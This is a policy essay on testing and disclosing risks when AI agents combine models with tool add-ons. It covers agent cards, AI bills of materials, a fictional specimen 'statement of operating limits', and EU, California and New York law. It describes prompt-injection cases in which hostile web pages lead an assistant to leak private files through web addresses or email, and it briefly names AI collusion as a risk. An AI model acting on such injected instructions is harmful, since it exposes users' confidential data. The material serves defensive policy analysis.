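In the Agent-to-Agent protocol, a card is a file that other programs can read. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample card for a data analysis agent, which lists its version, login methods and skills, such as running statistical tests. A lead agent can use such cards to choose a partner automatically. The provider can sign a card, but *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that a signature shows only where the card came from and that nobody has altered it, so the card's claims could still be false or unsafe.

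The practitioners who took part in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted something more like a nutrition label, listing the tools and MCP servers an agent uses, how autonomous it is, and evidence that it has only the access it needs. An integrator could use this to spot the lethal trifecta, but a list of connected tools doesn't show whether anyone has tested them together.

A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's parts. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of the minimum contents of such an inventory for AI systems. It covers models, datasets, tools, connections to outside services and protocols between agents. One field, for security metrics, could hold a failure rate, but no field records which combinations of components the producer tested. The group considered a field for the system's autonomy but decided against it for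 now. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency Supply and Demand Based Paths Toward AIBOMs* (2026), published in June, using such inventories at scale will still require consensus on minimum elements and standards.

Researchers have suggested inventories that cover add-ons in more detail:

- *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes adding prompts, memory and MCP servers, though only as a concept.
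- *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) records each skill's version, permissions, dependencies and known flaws, along with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the skill's contents do.
- *AgentFlow* (2026) works from an agent's source code to map which agents can call which tools and what those tools can reach.

The map in *AgentFlow* is the most useful of these for finding dangerous combinations, because it could show that one agent has both a file reader and a web reader. It would be less reliable for a server whose code is on someone else's machine.

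*Policy Cards* (2025) argues that model and system cards describe how a developer trained or tested a system but not how it must behave in use. It proposes a set of rules that software can read. A statement of operating limits could similarly include test results for people to read and the resulting rules in a form that a harness can enforce.

### What the statement should contain

The statement should begin by listing the exact configurations tested. For each one, it should give the versions of the model, harness and add-ons, their permissions, and the test dates. Hashes would let integrators confirm that they have the same files.

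The statement should also name the classes of add-on that the developer did not test, or readers may assume those add-ons are approved. Classes based on access, such as "anything that can make payments", are better than product names because they also cover products that don't exist yet.

If the developer advises against a combination, it should explain why and offer an alternative where there is one. A drug label that said only "may interact with other medicines" would not help a doctor much. The developer should also say which precautions it has taken and which it leaves to the integrator, as the FDA asks of device manufacturers.

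Each failure rate needs a definition of failure, the number of runs, a confidence interval and a description of any attack used in the test.

Events such as a new model version or an additional add-on should void the statement. It also needs an expiry date, because remote add-ons can change without anyone noticing.

The statement should say where to report failures, because integrators will find some that the developer missed. The EMA guideline recommends that companies consider further studies if new information about a drug's interactions emerges after approval. An AI developer could do the same, but only if it learns of the failures.

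### A specimen for the office assistant

The specimen below is fictional. All its products, dates, numbers and promises are invented.

| Heading | Specimen text (invented) |
|---|---|
| Configuration tested | Model M 4.1 in harness H 2.3, with file reader 1.6, web reader 3.2 (stored pages only) and mail sender 2.0. The assistant could email any address without approval. We tested it from 2 to 13 November 2026. |
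| Failure rates | With a hostile web page, private text reached an outside address in 6 of 300 runs (2.0%; 95% interval 0.7% to 4.3%). With ordinary pages, an email went to the wrong colleague in 3 of 300 runs (1.0%; 0.2% to 2.9%). We used a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who adapts may succeed more often. |
| Not tested | Add-ons that run code, change files or make payments; second AI models; more than three add-ons at once. |
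| Advised against | Do not combine the file reader with a web reader that makes live requests, because web addresses can carry private text out. Do not let the tested configuration email outside addresses unattended. The integrator must restrict the mail sender to approved recipients; we do not do this by default. |
| Void if | The model, the harness or any add-on changes; a tool's description changes; somebody connects another add-on; or the date is later than 13 February 2027. |
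| Report failures to | The developer's safety desk, which replies within five working days and adds confirmed failures to this statement. |

The developer in this example advises against unattended use of a configuration it has tested. A tested configuration may still be unsafe, and a statement that listed only successful tests would omit the results integrators need most.

An integrator can also use the failure rates to estimate its own risk, which grows with each hostile page the assistant reads. If each reading has an independent 2% chance of causing a leak, an assistant that reads 35 such pages is slightly more likely than not to leak something. At 4.3%, the upper end of the interval, the same is true after 16 pages.

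The specimen statement requires 600 runs. Testing every pair of 20 add-ons would take 57,000 runs, which is enough for 95 statements of this size. A developer could therefore cover many popular configurations without testing everything.

### Would a statement help in practice?

Many people would not read a statement of operating limits. The high approval rates for permission prompts in Claude Code suggest that people pay less attention to warnings they see constantly. But those prompts interrupt people in the middle of a task, whereas a company would consult the statement when choosing and connecting add-ons, and may have staff whose job is to read it. Office workers who install three add-ons themselves are much less likely to look, so the harness should enforce the limits for them by default.

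The statement would also go out of date quickly. A statement about GPT-6 Astra would have described OpenAI's newest version for less than three months before the GPT-6.2 Astra system card came out. Add-ons change too, often silently, as Kraishan found in the official MCP registry. An integrator can slow this by keeping the tested versions of add-ons it runs itself, although it may then miss security fixes. It can't do this with a remote server. An integrator with an expired statement would at least know that nobody has tested the current configuration, which is hard to find out now.

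A more serious objection is that developers could use the statement to shift blame to integrators. Aviation offers some evidence for this concern. According to the FAA pamphlet, the installer is responsible for compatibility, but most installation instructions don't explain how to determine it, and doing so can be very difficult on a highly modified aircraft. Installers therefore often lack the information they need to meet this responsibility, though the pamphlet doesn't show how often they get it wrong.

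An AI developer could do the same by printing one sentence that tells integrators to check everything themselves. To prevent this, a statement should have to include results for at least some popular add-ons and tests that integrators can run. A good example of such a test in the pamphlet comes from the instructions for one type of satellite navigation system, which explain how to check that other equipment on the aircraft does not interfere with the system.

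Publishing failure rates could also help attackers choose a target. An attacker who read the specimen would learn that hostile web pages sometimes work against that configuration. But attackers can often find this out privately by connecting the same model to the same add-ons, while most integrators lack the time or skill to do so. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's minimum list includes links to databases of known vulnerabilities, so that users can decide whether to deploy a model when there is a known risk. This suggests that the agencies behind the list think such information helps defenders enough to justify sharing it, though the list doesn't measure the effect on attacks.

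The developer can reduce the danger by publishing the type of attack and its success rate but not the text that worked. It can also withhold the details of a flaw until it has a fix, as Cyata did when it published its findings about the Git server only after Anthropic had fixed the flaws. But a fix can take months, and integrators need to know in the meantime which add-ons to keep apart. Even a warning without details gives an attacker a hint of where to look.

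## Who must test and disclose combinations under the law?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish which add-ons it has tested with its model. The AI Act comes closer because it requires developers to give integrators some information about connecting a model to other software, and it will require companies in sensitive fields to test the finished system. Neither duty requires anyone to test an ordinary office assistant as a finished system.

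The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the Act's terms for the parties. A "provider" develops a model or system and puts it on the market, or into use, under its own name. A company that builds an assistant around a model is a "downstream provider", and an organisation that uses an AI system in its work is a "deployer". The Act has no separate term for add-on authors, who appear only as third parties that supply tools to somebody else.

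### What model developers must tell integrators

Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The European Commission's *Article 53* page says the documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, which include how the model interacts, or can be used to interact, with outside hardware or software. The documentation must also cover the types of system that can contain the model and the versions of relevant software.

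A developer could probably satisfy the item on outside software by explaining how its model calls tools through MCP. The list does not require the result of a test with a file reader and a web reader. The developer must record how it tested the model and what it found, but the right to request that record belongs to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and national authorities, not to integrators.

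An integrator could argue that the law requires more disclosure. If a developer knows that its model leaks documents when it has certain tools, that is surely a limitation, and nobody can understand the model well without knowing about it. I find this reading plausible, but it covers only failures the developer has already found.

Providers who publish a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. An integrator who adds a small open model as a second model may therefore not be entitled to any documentation for it.

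According to a European Commission FAQ, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, lets downstream providers report a developer that has withheld the required information. Complaints must give reasons and cannot be anonymous.

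Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. The European Commission treats all versions that a developer derives from one large initial training run as the same model, so the later deadline may also apply to a version released in 2026 under a new name. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it does, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

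The Commission does not seem to have published any enforcement decision about combinations of models and add-ons. The FAQ applies the existing rules to agents and calls the Commission's thinking about them "only preliminary".

### What the Code of Practice asks of the most capable models

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can add other models to the group, and may do so because of a model's use of tools.

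Most large developers have chosen to show compliance through a voluntary code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists access to tools, including other AI models, as a possible source of systemic risk. It has separate entries for interactions with other AI systems and for a model's tendency to collude with them. The Code also treats the same model with different tools as different versions, so a developer can't assume that a test result without tools applies to every version.

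The main testing rule requires signatories to test a model with tools and software at least as good as a relevant attacker would have. Testing must also match how they expect customers to use the model, for example by giving it equivalent tools. To predict this use, signatories consider integrations planned for the model and those they know people already use with similar models.

Each signatory then sends the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, much like the "void if" line in a statement of operating limits. The signatory may have to update the report if the model gets access to additional tools or if customers materially change how they integrate it.

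Integrators may never read any of the report, because signatories publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code also concerns very large harms. Its four compulsory topics are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must look for other risks too, such as those to privacy, but a risk is systemic only if it significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. A leak of one office's contract would not qualify, though a flaw that made thousands of assistants leak data might.

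### High-risk systems

The EU has postponed the strictest duties, which apply to AI systems in sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation that directly covers combinations. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, it must describe how the system interacts, or can be used to interact, with outside hardware or software, "including with other AI systems". The provider must also describe any third-party tools it used, how the components feed into each other, and how it tested the system, with dated and signed test reports. This file is for authorities and the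 bodies that certify products, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation* shows, and customers have no general right to it.

Providers must also manage the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3 defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. If a provider can expect customers to connect a mail sender to its recruitment assistant, it must consider the risks even if its instructions forbid the connection.

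How far this goes is uncertain. With so many MCP servers available, it is easy to foresee that somebody will connect one, but much harder to foresee which one. The law firm White & Case, in its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), lists "reasonably foreseeable misuse" among the core concepts that are undefined or whose definitions raise as many questions as they answer. A sensible approach would be to anticipate classes of add-on instead of particular products.

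### When an integrator takes over the provider's duties

An integrator can become the provider of a high-risk system it did not build. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens if the integrator puts its own name on the system, makes a "substantial modification" to it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Connecting an add-on could be a substantial modification, depending on what the add-on does.

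CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone uses it at work to screen CVs. Under the rule on changes of purpose, their employer could then become the provider of a high-risk system. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls the rule potentially a "massive time bomb" because companies may not realise this has happened.

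The original provider must then help the new one. Since the July 2026 amendments, this explicitly includes disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving technical access for testing. Of the Act's disclosure duties, this one comes closest to what an integrator needs. But a provider can avoid it by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, as Microsoft does in the Copilot example.

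Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers who offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, and this includes many MCP servers. Suppliers of general-purpose models are not exempt, even if the model is open.

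Connecting tools is very unlikely to make an integrator the provider of the *model*. The European Commission says this happens only when a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. An add-on uses no training compute, so it would not meet this threshold even if it produced a gain as large as the one on Anthropic's chart-reading tasks.

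### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers of "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

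Under SB 53, a developer that forbids customers to connect its model to payment systems would have to publish that restriction. But the law doesn't require the developer to restrict what customers connect, or to test add-ons before allowing customers to connect any they choose.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It too regulates the developers of frontier models, so someone who only writes an MCP server has no duties under it. Under other state bills, such as Illinois's SB 315, a duty on developers likewise covers add-ons only if the text requires the developer to test the model with other people's tools.

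### A worked case

Suppose a company in France builds the office assistant for its own staff in March 2027. It writes its own harness, uses a general-purpose model from a developer that has signed the Code, and connects two outside MCP servers. One is a free, open-source file reader, and the other is a paid web reader that runs on its supplier's machines and shows only stored pages. One night the supplier switches the web reader to live requests. A hostile web page then causes the assistant to send a client's contract to a stranger by putting the text in a web address. Nobody had tested the model with both the file reader and the live version of the web reader.

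Now suppose the same thing happens in March 2028 to an assistant that ranks job applicants, and that the leaked document is a CV. The duties under the AI Act are quite different:

| Party | Office work, 2027 | Ranking applicants, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Explain how the model can work with outside software; assess systemic risks with realistic tools | The same, plus a written agreement to help the company comply |
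| Company | No duty to test the combination | Assess foreseeable risks, test the system and document both servers |
| Author of the file reader | None | None, because the tool is open-source |
| Supplier of the web reader | None | A written agreement to help the company comply |

In the first case, everyone may have obeyed the Act. The Code commits the developer to testing with tools like those it expects customers to use, which should include file and web access, but the developer would be looking for systemic risks. The company was entitled to the developer's documentation, which probably explained how to connect a server and did not mention this pair. The web reader's supplier had no duty under the Act to announce the switch. Other laws still apply. For example, if the contract contained personal data, EU data protection law required the company to keep that data secure.

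In the second case, the company has a weak legal position. It had to assess foreseeable risks, and a change in a remote tool's behaviour is surely one. It also needed an agreement with the web reader's supplier, and a good one would have required the supplier to give notice of changes.

Getting that agreement may be difficult. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that the operator of a web service may not know that a high-risk system is using it, because the connection may not exist until the agent is running. Schnurr also draws on the Act's explanatory text (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 88*), which refers to tools "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". The French company incorporated the web reader, because it connected the tool itself. If an agent had found the service on its own, it would be much less clear whether the company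 had incorporated it.

### Who should bear the duty?

The main argument for making the developer test combinations is efficiency. If a thousand companies connect the same model to the same two popular add-ons, one thorough test by the developer is much cheaper than a thousand poor ones. The developer is also the only party that can retrain the model when it fails. But it cannot test add-ons it has never heard of, and it doesn't know how sensitive a customer's documents are.

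The Code deals with this by limiting part of the duty to integrations the developer knows about. That is fair, but a developer that learns less about its customers then has less to test. A separate duty to monitor models after release reduces this problem, if the AI Office enforces it.

The argument for placing the duty on the integrator is that only it can run the whole configuration. Schnurr argues that assessing the risks of several agents working together typically requires analyzing the full system. The UK already asks something similar of integrators in a voluntary code, ETO AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. Under the code, developers and system operators should give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, assess the risk of those permissions, and check outside suppliers.

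But many integrators can't do the work. Some won't know they have the duty, as in the Copilot example, and others will lack the information they need, as aircraft installers often do.

An add-on's author is the first to know when the add-on changes. In the French case, a one-line notice that the web reader now made live requests might have prevented the leak. Schnurr worries about requiring much more than that, because suppliers who see the duties as uncertain or excessive may refuse to serve high-risk systems at all, including useful ones in medicine. Schnurr therefore proposes applying the duty only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, who would pass requests on to their own suppliers.

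I think this proposal would leave out too much. Integrators are least likely to have examined, or to have a contract for, the add-ons that an agent connects while running. Suppliers could also prohibit high-risk use in their terms, although Schnurr would not let them rely on this if they knew about the use and had accepted it. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, and a narrow duty would suit firms that supply models and tools to others. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and its point about volunteers and small web services is good.

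It would be better to divide these duties by what each party can easily find out. Tool authors would state what their tools can read, change and send, and give notice when that changes. Model developers would test popular kinds of add-on together and report the failures they find, whether or not the customer's use is high-risk. The integrator would test the finished configuration and be responsible for it.

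This still doesn't work for an office worker who connects three add-ons. No realistic law will make that person run 300 tests, so the duty would have to fall on the company that makes the harness. That company may well be the system's provider under the AI Act, but the Act doesn't require the company to check the combination if the system is only an office assistant.
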